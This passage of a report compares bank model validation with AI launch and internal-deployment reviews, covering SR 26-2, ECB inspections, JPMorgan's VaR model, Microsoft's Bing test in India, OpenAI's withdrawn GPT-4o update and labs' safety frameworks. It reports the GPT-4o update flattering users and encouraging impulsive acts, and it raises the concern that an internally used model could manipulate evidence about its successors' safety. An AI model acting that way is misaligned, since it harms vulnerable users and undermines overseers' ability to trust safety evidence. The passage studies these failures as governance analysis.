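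Employees may notice a change that no automatic rule covers, which is why Microsoft added a reporting channel. Some employees had protested publicly about the company's work for the Israeli military well before August 2025. But *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, from the business and human rights research group IHRB, argues that Microsoft acted because of journalism and the legal review that followed, not staff complaints. An anonymous channel makes it safer to raise a concern, but the first review also began with employees' concerns, and it found nothing wrong.

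## Whether a full review finds the faults

A risky use that reaches full review still gets through if the reviewers don't see what is wrong with it. Banks offer the best test of how often this happens, because many of their models make forecasts that the bank can later compare with what happened. If a model predicts that 2% of a group of borrowers will default each year, but 4% do year after year, the model is wrong. Few hospitals or technology companies have such a clear check on their AI tools.

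The evidence from banking is not reassuring. European inspectors found thousands of faults in models that banks were already using with official approval, and economists found that German banks' models understated how many borrowers would default. Some of the faults look like honest mistakes, but others seem to come from people who would benefit from a low risk estimate, and reviewers have a harder time catching those.

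### How a bank checks a model

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, set out three parts of model validation, and its 2026 replacement, SR 26-2, kept them. Suppose a bank has built a model that estimates how likely each small business is to default within a year.

The validators first check the model's conceptual soundness, or whether its design makes sense. They read the documentation, question the data and assumptions, and review the developers' tests. They might discover that the developers used only loans from years of economic growth, so the data don't cover a recession. If the model is too complicated to judge from theory, they can compare its estimates with those of a different model.

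The next part of the review is outcomes analysis, which compares forecasts with what happened. One form, back-testing, uses a period that the developers did not use to build the model. Suppose the model gave each of 1,000 businesses a 2% chance of default, so it predicted 20 defaults. If 25 defaulted, the validators would have little reason to worry, because at least that many would default about 15% of the time even if the model were accurate. If 35 defaulted, luck would be a poor explanation, because the chance of at least that many defaults would be less than one in 500. These odds assume that businesses default independently. Many default together in a recession, so a sensible validator would look at several years before blaming the model.

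Back-testing is much weaker when there are few cases. If the bank lends to only 50 large companies and the model gives each a 2% chance of default, the model predicts one default. Even if the true chance were 4%, the bank would see two or fewer defaults about two-thirds of the time, and nobody would have much reason to suspect that the model had estimated the risk at half its true level.

The third part, monitoring, continues as long as the bank uses the model. Validators check whether its performance has worsened because the customers, the products or the economy have changed. They also check whether staff have started using it for something new.

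Outcomes analysis can't replace the first step. The invented hospital tool that ranks patients by predicted cost, for example, would probably pass a back-test against actual costs despite its racial bias.

Good tests don't help if nobody has to act on the results, which is why both versions of the guidance call for effective challenge. The Federal Reserve wrote in 2011 that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. A junior validator might have the competence to notice the missing recession but lack the influence to get the developers to add it.

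How closely validators examine a model depends on its materiality. The same default model might be immaterial in a $50 million pilot and highly material when it is used for $50 billion of loans. Under the 2026 guidance, a bank may do little more with an immaterial model than list it, monitor it and watch for signs that it is becoming important. The bank judges materiality itself, so a mistake can send a faulty model to a light review, just as a wrong answer on an AI intake form can.

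### What the new US guidance relaxed

US regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on April 17, 2026. The new text keeps the main ideas but asks for less.

| | 2011 (SR 11-7) | 2026 (SR 26-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Which banks | All that the Federal Reserve supervises, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that produce estimates, including some based on expert judgment | Only "complex" quantitative methods, excluding simple arithmetic and fixed rules |
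| Generative and agentic AI | Not yet an issue | Excluded |
| How often to review a model | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Who validates | Generally staff who neither built nor use the model and have no stake in the result | Rigor matters more than the organization chart |
| If a bank doesn't follow it | Banks "should" bring their policies into line | No supervisory criticism for that alone |

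Under the new guidance, validation generally happens before a model's first use, but an urgent business need may justify using the model sooner. In that case, the Federal Reserve suggests telling the people affected about the model's limitations and adding controls, such as a cap on its use or closer monitoring. This exception is sensible in a real emergency, but the people who want the model usually decide how urgent the need is, and the guidance sets no deadline for finishing the validation.

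Despite the promise not to criticize banks, regulators may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. Under the guidance, a bank therefore won't be criticized just for skipping a validation, and it may hear from its supervisor only once the consequences are serious.

The case for these changes is reasonable. Validators who must review every minor model each year have less time for the models that could cause the bank to fail, and a small lender with a few simple models may not need the same procedures as a global bank. Whether the lighter rules let more faults through will depend on whether banks use the time saved to review their most important models.

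The exclusion of generative and agentic AI matters most for AI use cases. The agencies excluded them because the technology is new and changing quickly. They say a bank should use its general risk management to decide what controls such tools need. The principles still apply to older kinds of AI, such as a machine-learning model that predicts defaults. Default models are also easier to validate than chatbots, because a year after the forecast the bank knows who defaulted. A chatbot gives thousands of different answers, and somebody has to decide which were wrong.

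The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced the guidance in *Model Risk Management* (2026) and said that the agencies would ask for public comment on banks' use of AI "in the near future." On July 9, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consulting firm CRA, still described this request for information as planned.

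Supervisors have begun to write guides for their own examiners. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers in September. The OCC followed on November 4 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), which covers generative and agentic AI. ("Super intelligence" is the federal government's new term for artificial intelligence in general.) The OCC suggests that controls should increase with the consequences of a failure, however sophisticated the technology is. For example, a simple agent that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Uses with higher stakes may call for more independent validation.

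That is a better basis for a risk tier than technical complexity. But the law firm Morrison Foerster says in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the OCC's framework doesn't establish supervisory expectations for banks. An examiner can ask how a bank validated its AI agent, but the framework doesn't tell the bank what validation it has to do.

### What inspectors found in approved models

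The largest public test of whether model reviews find faults comes from the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's biggest banks. Once supervisors approve them, these banks may use their own models to calculate how much capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) they need. Each loan counts toward a total called risk-weighted assets, with riskier loans counting for more, and the bank must hold capital equal to a percentage of that total. A lower risk estimate therefore reduces the capital the bank needs.

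In 2016 the ECB began re-examining models that banks were already using. Its *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) describes 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, which produced more than 5,800 findings, or about 29 per investigation. The inspectors rated about 30% of the findings as severe.

Most investigations had at least one severe finding. For models of lending to households and small businesses, 67% of investigations had a severe finding about the estimated probability of default. Of those that also examined how much the bank would lose on each default, 95% had one about that estimate. For portfolios where defaults are rare, such as loans to large companies, 96% of investigations had at least one severe finding about the two estimates. Banks had few defaults of their own to learn from in these portfolios, so they relied more on outside data, and some had trouble finding data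 that matched their borrowers.

Some of the mistakes were simple. The rules require banks to calculate a default rate for each year and then average those rates. In several investigations, inspectors found that the bank had instead divided total defaults by total borrowers across all years. The ECB illustrates the difference with a hypothetical bank that is growing during good times.

| Year | Borrowers | Defaults | Default rate |
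|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 25 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 800 | 30 | 3.8% |
| 3 | 1,200 | 35 | 2.9% |
| 4 | 1,500 | 40 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 1,800 | 45 | 2.5% |
| 6 | 2,100 | 50 | 2.4% |
| 7 | 2,400 | 55 | 2.3% |

The average of the seven yearly rates is 3.1%. Dividing the 280 defaults by the 10,300 borrowers gives 2.7%, which understates the risk by about 11.5% because the later, safer years have more borrowers and so count for more. Other banks lowered the rate by including customers who had no loans or credit lines at the time and so were less likely to default.

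A validator could find either mistake by checking the calculation, without waiting to see who defaults. Most banks calculated default rates correctly, though. More than 70% of the investigations into household and small-business models ended without a severe finding on this calculation.

In a separate review, the inspectors examined how 55 banks governed their credit models. Internal validation, which is supposed to catch such faults, accounted for 14 of the 45 formal findings, more than any other topic. Validators often lacked some of the appropriate tests, or clear numerical thresholds for failing a back-test. At some banks they were not independent enough. Some internal audit departments, which check the validators' work, had too few people or too little expertise.

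These results probably overstate how bad the average model was. The ECB reviewed nearly all the models for trading risks but chose the credit models for their size and perceived weakness. It judged weakness partly from the banks' own validation and audit reports, so in some cases the validators may have found a problem that the bank hadn't fixed. The ECB also counted departures from the rules as findings, and it acknowledges that some arose because national supervisors had read the rules differently or given too little guidance. It concluded that banks could generally keep using their models.

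The ECB's response resembled conditional approval. Banks don't usually publish how often their own validators reject a model or attach conditions, so the ECB's decisions are the nearest substitute. Of 253 decisions, 74% contained at least one limitation, meaning a restriction on how the bank may use the model or a correction to its output. For example, the ECB might set a minimum for the estimated losses on a group of loans, which it considered milder than withdrawing permission to use the model. The 74% isn't quite the share of models with conditions, because 59 of the decisions were second rulings on the same investigations. About 30% of the decisions approved a significant change to a model.

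Limitations took effect at once, but more than 40% of the required fixes had deadlines of 12 to 18 months, and only a quarter had shorter ones. An AI committee could likewise restrict a tool immediately and lift the restriction once the team has proved that it fixed the fault.

The ECB estimated that the limitations and approved changes would raise the risk-weighted assets covered by the investigated models by 12%, or about €275 billion. If banks had to hold capital worth 8% of that increase, they would need another €22 billion. The median increase per investigation was 10% but the average was 26%, so a few models must have needed much larger corrections.

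In a press release, the ECB (2021) explained the €275 billion increase by saying that banks "held more risks than they previously estimated." That is probably true, but the increase doesn't measure how much risk they had missed, because the ECB also imposed limitations where estimates were very uncertain or risk management was poor. The ECB designed these limitations to guard against too little capital, so they would not offset a model that overestimated risk. Even if the banks' errors had been evenly split between overestimates and underestimates, this method would have increased the total.

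The review had some of its effect before any inspector arrived. Some banks improved their models, and others withdrew requests for changes when they realized that the new model would fail. Some asked to give up a model and return to a simpler method. This is direct evidence of the deterrence that defenders of AI gates describe, in a setting where banks knew that the inspectors would examine the model itself.

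These figures don't measure the share of faults that the banks' own validators caught, because the validators had presumably fixed many before the ECB came. A company could estimate that share by having two groups review the same tools separately. Suppose an outside group finds 40 faults, and the company's usual reviewers also found 20 of them. That suggests the usual reviewers find about half of all faults. The true share is probably lower, since both groups are likely to miss the same well-hidden faults.

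### Honest errors and convenient ones

Some models fail because their builders misunderstood the world. Colliard (2015) recounts that in August 2007 Goldman Sachs suffered several events in a row that were, by its own models, 25 standard deviations from normal. Under those models, one such event should happen only once every 10¹³⁵ years. The models used a bell curve, which makes extreme events almost impossible, and that is enough to explain the failure. Colliard mentions the case while discussing a different problem, which arises when a bank uses a model's output to satisfy investors or regulators and so has a reason to prefer one answer.

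Economists looked for this second kind in German loan records. Germany began letting banks use their own models to set capital requirements in 2007, but supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, and only once they trusted each model. So for several years, a large bank's estimates of default risk affected its capital requirements for some loans but not for others. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared the two groups of loans through 2012.

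Many companies borrow from more than one bank, which makes the comparison possible. Suppose two banks lend to the same manufacturer, and only the first bank's estimate affects that bank's capital requirement. Both banks estimate the chance that the manufacturer will default within a year, so their estimates should be similar on average. But for the same company in the same year, estimates that affected capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower than those that didn't. That implied capital requirements 12.5% to 17.5% lower.

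Actual defaults showed that the lower estimates were wrong. If the banks had used the true default rates for the loans under the new system, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76%. The estimates that didn't affect capital weren't biased downward.

Several details suggest that incentives explain the gap. It was largest where banks gained most from a low estimate, such as when they were short of capital. It was also wider under the version of the rules that gave banks more discretion. Banks charged higher interest on the loans in the model-based group, which suggests that the people setting rates knew these borrowers were risky despite the low official estimates.

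The models understated risk most for new loans. They understated 2010 default rates by about one percentage point more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. This doesn't mean that anyone falsified the numbers, since the estimated risk of existing loans did not change significantly when a bank moved them to the new system. Behn and colleagues compare the pattern to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. They accept that other explanations are possible, but think the most natural one is that banks used their discretion to reduce their capital requirements.

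A bank can get a low estimate through a series of choices that each look defensible. In one of the ECB's hypothetical examples, the average default rate is 1.6% if the bank uses data from 2005 to 2017 and 0.8% if it starts in 2013, after the financial crisis. A developer could argue that recent data is more relevant. Three smaller choices that each lower the estimate by 10% would together lower it by 27% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73), about the size of the gap in Germany. A validator who asks whether each choice is reasonable may approve all three and miss the bias, which is visible only to someone who checks whether the choices all change the estimate in the same direction.

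US data shows a similar pattern. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, studied loans made jointly by several banks, where each bank reported its own estimate of the same borrower's probability of default at the same time. Their data covers 15 banks and 14,870 loans from 2010 to 2013. Across a bank's whole portfolio, the estimates differed by as much as one percentage point between banks with little capital and banks with plenty, which is a wide gap given that the median estimate for a loan was 0.7%.

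Banks with less capital reported lower risk, even after Plosser and Santos accounted for lasting differences between banks, including their attitude to risk. The pattern was stronger for loans to private companies, where outsiders have less information to contradict the bank. The low-capital banks' estimates also explained the interest rates on the loans less well, which suggests the banks may have left out some of what they knew.

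This study is weaker than the German one because it measures each bank against the median of the banks that share the loan, and the median can be wrong too. Some of the banks were also still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet determine their capital. Banks can also disagree for innocent reasons. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, links disagreement about the same borrower to differences in credit models and in access to private information, as well as to incentives.

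The two main studies also differ on which loans had the most bias. In the German study, Behn and colleagues found that banks understated risk most for the safest borrowers. In the American one, Plosser and Santos found that the bias at low-capital banks was greater for riskier borrowers. Both teams point to the same feature of the capital formula, which is that a given change in estimated default risk changes required capital more when the risk is low. Behn and colleagues reason that banks lower their estimates where a small change saves the most capital, while Plosser and Santos reason that banks must lower the estimates for risky loans further to save the same amount. Because this explanation fits opposite results, it isn't strong evidence for either, and the case that incentives caused the bias rests mainly on the comparison of identical borrowers and the link to banks' need for capital.

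The loan officers who altered customers' figures to pass a cut-off caused the same problem more crudely, by changing the facts that went into a model. These banks seem instead to have ended up with models that were too generous from the start. Keeping every version of a form would expose the officers' changes but not a biased choice of data.

Better-trained validators can find more of the honest errors, such as averaging default rates the wrong way. Finding biased judgments requires a comparison with something the model's owners don't control. For instance, a validator could check whether the estimates match the interest rates the bank charges, since the bank already has that data. Supervisors can also compare banks with each other. When the ECB did this after its inspections, it made additional findings in some cases.

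Plosser and Santos also argue for penalties, because at the time of their study banks faced no specified penalty when a model performed poorly. They warn that a bank that expects its supervisor to compare its estimates with other banks' may report what it thinks the others will report. The estimates would then agree without being right.

The final Basel III standards, the global rules on bank capital, no longer let banks use their own models to estimate losses on certain loan portfolios where defaults are rare. These portfolios have too few defaults for banks to build a reliable model or for validators to prove one wrong.

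## Whether reviewers can stop a launch the business wants

A reviewer who finds a fault still needs somebody to act on it, and getting that action is hardest when the business wants to launch. In three well-documented cases, one at a bank and two involving OpenAI, the organization had a review procedure and some warning of trouble, but the launch went ahead. These cases became public through an investigation, a whistleblower and a company's apology. They can't show how often reviewers fail to stop a launch, because outsiders seldom hear about the launches that reviewers quietly stop.

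### JPMorgan's new risk model

In early 2012, traders in JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office were building a huge position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers default. The bank limited such positions using value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the most a portfolio should lose on all but its worst days. If a portfolio's daily VaR at the 95% level is $100 million, it should lose more than that on only about one trading day in 20.

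The London office's traders broke the bank's risk limits 330 times in the first four months of the year, according to Mother Jones' *I Can’t Keep This Going*, which covers a US Senate investigation. During that period the office also got a new VaR model. The Senate investigators, quoted in Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, said the model cut the calculated risk by 50% overnight. They said its developer also ran it, at the request of the portfolio's manager, that parts of it were untested, and that somebody had to upload key trading data by hand every day.

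As an invented example, suppose the limit is $100 million and the old model puts the portfolio's VaR at $120 million, so the traders have to shrink their position by a sixth. A new model that halves every estimate puts the same portfolio at $60 million. The traders no longer have to sell anything, and they could increase the position by two-thirds before reaching the limit. The old model would put the VaR of that larger position at $200 million, twice the limit.

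A risk committee approved the new model, and Mother Jones reports that approval for the changes in how the bank measured risk went up to the chief executive, Jamie Dimon. The bank also reported the breaches to its regulator, the OCC, whose officials later told the Senate that they had been concentrating on parts of the bank they considered riskier. Another of the bank's risk models indicated that losses could reach $6.3 billion, but a risk manager in the unit dismissed it, and the bank later lost more than $6.2 billion.

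The committee had reason to be suspicious of a sudden 50% drop in estimated risk, because the people who wanted the new model were over a limit and the model would bring them back under it. A bank can have good reasons to replace a model, and the old one may have overstated the risk. But the committee could have run both models side by side and kept the old limit in force until somebody independent had explained the difference.

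The risk managers lacked the independence and standing to insist on that, whatever they thought of the model. JPMorgan concluded in its *CIO Task Force Update* of July 2012 that risk management in the unit had been ineffective and that scrutiny had not kept up with the growing complexity of the trades. The bank's task force also found that the unit's risk committee met infrequently and that some risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the traders. The unit's chief risk officer was new and still learning the job while the traders were building the position.

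In early May, the bank examined the new model, found errors in how staff had implemented it, and went back to the previous one. It also replaced the unit's leaders. By April 2013 the bank was using at least its fourth VaR model for these trades since January 2012, according to a Bloomberg report reproduced in Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* (2013). JPMorgan said it made the latest change for consistency with similar products elsewhere in the bank.

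### The Bing test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI set up their joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful new models before anyone outside used them. Microsoft (2023) described the procedure in a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit. The two companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its later use in a product. Their teams documented in detail the risks they had found, how they had measured them and what they had done about them. Microsoft then did its own safety review of the finished product. The joint process began in 2021, and Microsoft cited GPT-4 as a model that had gone through it.

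Roose (2024) reports that Microsoft quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently resigned as a governance researcher at OpenAI, told the New York Times in June 2024 that he had been told Microsoft did not have the safety board's approval. By his account, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely toward users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

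Microsoft first denied this. Its spokesman, Frank Shaw, said the tests in India had not used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he said that "after more research" the company had found that Bing did run a small test with results from an early version of what became GPT-4. He added that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand but had approved it later. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company was proud of its safety record but did not address the test.

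Kokotajlo was partly repeating what others had told him, but Microsoft's reversal confirms his main claim. The reversal also suggests that Microsoft could not easily tell which model it had shown to which users, even when a newspaper asked. A safety board that relies on the company to report its own tests cannot easily tell either.

Nobody may have meant to evade the board. An engineer who mixes a few results from a new model into an existing search engine may consider this an experiment, not a release. The companies could have avoided this confusion by requiring a review before any outside user sees a model's output, even in a small test.

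Microsoft's test of Bing Chat in India produced a warning. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* describes user complaints from November 2022, about three months before Microsoft announced the chatbot to the world. After the announcement, the chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, and Microsoft limited each one to five turns. A review of the Indian complaints might have led Microsoft to set that limit before the wider release, although the company hasn't said who read them.

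Approval is also weaker when it comes after a test has started, even if the reviewers look at the same evidence. Beforehand, the team has to persuade the board to allow the test, but once it is running, the board has to find a reason to end it. The team can also point out that nothing terrible has happened so far.

TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the test among the red flags that led OpenAI's nonprofit board to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. The company brought him back within days and replaced several directors. The dispute was about Altman's candor more than any one launch, but it shows that a board can have the formal power to remove a chief executive and be unable to make the removal last.

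Fortune (2024) reported in September that Altman was leaving OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which until then could only make recommendations. The committee also gained the authority to oversee safety evaluations and to delay a launch until the company had dealt with its concerns. Its new chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, so his main job doesn't depend on OpenAI's launch schedule.

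### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

Seven months later, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and had to withdraw it within days because it made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how the update came to be released.

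OpenAI put each candidate model through several checks. Automated tests measured its personality and its skill at tasks such as mathematics and coding. Experienced staff talked to it at length, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check." Safety tests, which could block a launch, concentrated on the harm a malicious user might do with the model. OpenAI also tested for problems such as deception and made-up facts, but used those results mainly to track progress. Finally, a small number of users tried the new model in an A/B test, which compares how different versions do with different users.

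The automated tests looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update, but some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, though some of its researchers were working on related problems. The company therefore had only the testers' vague objection to weigh against the favorable results, and it launched the update. It later called this decision "the wrong call."

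Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and A/B results over the testers. That's largely right, but the testers had not identified the fault precisely. Several were more worried about a change in tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy, so they might not have been able to tell OpenAI what to fix.

The A/B test was also a poor check on this fault. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes helped make the model too agreeable. The A/B test's measures included the same kind of ratings, so a model that had learned to please users would do well on them. The banks' validators faced a similar problem when they needed evidence not already shaped by a model's owners.

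An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one user in 1,000 is in a crisis that flattery would make worse. An A/B test with 10,000 people on the new version would include only ten of them, too few to noticeably change the average rating. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and one in 1,000 of them would be 500,000 people.

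OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The fast reversal limited the damage, though it didn't help anyone who acted on bad advice over the weekend. The reversal also supports the argument that monitoring after launch matters as much as approval before it.

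OpenAI then promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good and the only evidence of a problem is indirect or comes from testers' impressions. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. These changes give testers' doubts more weight, but OpenAI didn't explain who would decide when testers and the product team disagree.

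The Safety and Security Committee already had the power to delay launches, but OpenAI's account doesn't mention it. The company had treated the update as fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. A committee that can delay launches is little help if staff think of a model's personality as a matter of style rather than safety.

### Launches that reviewers did hold up

Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, has described a case in which the review went ahead despite pressure to skip it. She testified in a video deposition shown in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. TechYes (2026) reports that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go to the Deployment Safety Board. She testified that this was untrue. She had checked with Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer at the time, and his account did not match Altman's.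 According to AI Directory, she made sure the model went through the board anyway.

This is one person's account in a bitter lawsuit, and it leaves unclear whether the board found anything wrong. If it's accurate, though, the review happened because an executive senior enough to question Altman checked with the lawyer. A junior employee who heard that the legal department had granted an exemption would probably have accepted it. Companies could easily fix this by recognizing exemptions only when they are in writing, from the person with the authority to grant them, and copied to the board.

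In August 2025, Microsoft offered another company's model, Grok 4, only in a limited preview instead of launching it fully on its Azure cloud service. *Microsoft Slows Rollout of Elon Musk's Grok 4 AI Model* (Harikrishnan, 2025) attributes the decision to safety concerns. Microsoft was not cautious by default, since its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had moved quickly to add new models to Azure earlier that year. But Azure's customers could choose from many other models, so the delay did fairly little harm to the business.

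The strongest examples are still Microsoft's long review of Custom Neural Voice and Google's refusal of the credit scoring project. In both cases, the reviewers had access to senior people or the authority to rule on the deal.

### What separates the cases

| Case | Who made the decision | What favored going ahead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan's VaR model | A risk committee, with approval up to the chief executive | Traders were over their limits | Approved, then withdrawn after about three months |
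| Bing test in India | Microsoft started without the joint board | The test was small and already running | Approved afterwards |
| GPT-4o update | OpenAI, which doesn't say who | Good test results and happy users | Launched, then withdrawn within days |
| OpenAI model in Murati's testimony | Murati insisted on a review | Altman said it was exempt | Went to the board |
| Grok 4 on Azure | Microsoft | Customers' demand for new models | Limited preview |
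| Custom Neural Voice | A review panel, after consulting Microsoft's president | A valuable new product | Delayed over two years, then restricted |

The reporting line seems to matter, but reaching a senior executive isn't enough if that executive hears only from people who want to proceed. JPMorgan's changes went up to its chief executive, and the decision on Custom Neural Voice went up to Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, who was senior enough to overrule a product team. But Microsoft's panel was separate from the team that wanted the product and argued about it for two years, whereas JPMorgan's risk managers worked inside the trading unit and some did not feel free to object.

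Formal power to block a launch also matters, but only if the case reaches the people who have it. The Deployment Safety Board was supposed to review models in advance but was not able to do so in India. OpenAI's committee could delay launches, but a supposedly minor update to ChatGPT caused no concern. In Murati's case, an executive made sure that the board saw the model. Technical controls could ensure this more reliably than an alert executive. For instance, a company could set up its servers so that a new model can't answer outside users until the board has recorded its approval.

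Deadlines make this harder. Fortune (2024) reported that constant pressure to release products such as GPT-4o had strained OpenAI's safety teams. OpenAI had timed the model's first demonstration to upstage Google, which was about to present its own chatbot. In spring 2025, eight people told the Financial Times that OpenAI was giving testers only a few days to check new models, less than before, according to Storyboard18. A few days may be enough to run existing tests, but it's much less likely to be enough for a tester who suspects a problem to identify it, design a new test and persuade colleagues of the result.

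The shorter the deadline, therefore, the more a review depends on measures that already exist, and the less a new kind of doubt counts. A company can decide in advance how much weight to give such doubts. Let *p* be the chance that a tester's vague objection points to a real fault, *H* the harm of launching with that fault, and *C* the cost of a delay long enough to find and fix it. Waiting is worthwhile if

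*p* × *H* > *C*

If such objections are right one time in five, the company should wait whenever the harm would be more than five times the cost of the delay. A company that releases updates often could estimate *p* by recording every objection and later checking which were right. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, so it could have started such a record, though five updates are far too few for a reliable estimate. Without a record, people tend to remember the false alarms that delayed a launch and forget the objections that nobody followed up.

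Late decisions are also difficult because of escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep investing in a failing project because of what one has already put into it. The months a team has spent on a model are gone whether or not it launches, so only future costs and benefits should count. But stopping means admitting that the earlier work was wasted. The traders at JPMorgan showed this pattern when they kept adding to a position that was already in trouble. The Bing test may be another example, since people had to justify stopping it rather than starting it.

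But ordinary incentives explain the same behavior. A product team that expects large profits from a launch will resist a delay even if it has spent almost nothing so far, and the good test results are enough to explain OpenAI's decision on GPT-4o. If the problem is attachment to past work, a company can give the final decision to people who didn't approve the project. If the problem is expected profit, those people also need pay and promotion that don't depend on the launch, or they will want the launch as much as the team does.

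## How AI labs decide to use a new model inside the company

Reviewers of a product launch know what date they would be delaying, but a lab's first use of a new model on its own work may have no clear starting point. Engineers can ask an unfinished model for help with code as soon as its answers are good enough, and automated agents can run it on the company's systems, before the review for a public release begins. Some models never get a release review. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed in August 2026 that it had an internal model called Model 2 and no plans to release it.

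Internal use also brings a model close to the lab's most sensitive work. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the main worry is that a model used heavily at an AI company could influence how the company trains its next models and manipulate the evidence about whether they are safe. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, but withdrawing a model from internal use doesn't undo the changes it has already made to the lab's code.

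Labs still have good reasons to start using a new model inside the company early. Employees may notice faults that tests miss, and researchers who can't use their company's best model work more slowly than rivals who can use theirs.

### What the frameworks cover

Twelve companies, including Microsoft, Meta and xAI, have published policies on severe risks from their AI models, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. Twenty companies had promised to write such a policy, sixteen of them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

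These policies work much like the risk tiers in a hospital or a bank, except that the tier depends mainly on what the model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two tiers, High and Critical. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels," at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company takes extra precautions.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
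|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers extra scrutiny | Anthropic decides that a model is significantly riskier than those it has already reported on, or uses it for large-scale, fully autonomous research | A model reaches the High or Critical threshold | A model reaches a critical capability level |
| Is internal use covered? | Yes, for models that meet the test above | Yes; at Critical, safeguards must be in place during development, whatever the plans for release | Yes, for large-scale use of models with advanced AI research abilities |
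| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group | People inside the company |

Before some deployments, Google DeepMind's reviewers examine a safety case, a detailed analysis meant to show that the company has reduced the risks to a manageable level. Google DeepMind (2025) originally required this only before external launches, then announced that it was extending the requirement to large-scale internal deployments of models with advanced research abilities. Because the extension covers only large-scale deployments, a team can begin without a safety case by starting with a few users, and then grow. Microsoft's small Bing test went through a similar gap. A critique titled *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the latest version overall but calls its new governance section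 thin, with limited accountability to anyone outside the company.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reads one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then advises the leadership on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI publishes its findings with each frontier model release, which does little to inform people about models the company is using but hasn't released. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic found that the framework treats misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) during internal deployment much better than the previous version did, but thought the proposed safeguards against it inadequate. The critic also pointed out that the framework doesn't say how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works.

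### How Anthropic's rules work

Anthropic reviews models before deploying them internally, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on that process. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy covers what it must report afterwards in more detail than the review itself. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. If, between reports, it decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analyzed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

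The 30 days start when Anthropic concludes that a model is significantly riskier than its predecessors, not when staff start using it. If researchers begin using a model on March 1 and the company reaches that conclusion on May 1, the analysis is due by May 31, three months after the first use. If the company never reaches that conclusion, the model may not appear in a report unless Anthropic uses it for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Because Anthropic makes this judgment about its own model, this is still self-classification, but by a whole company instead of a single team.

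At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether deployment goes ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board. The board and the trust have to approve a risk report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, which is the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. Requiring more approvals for that argument makes sense because every lab in a race could use it.

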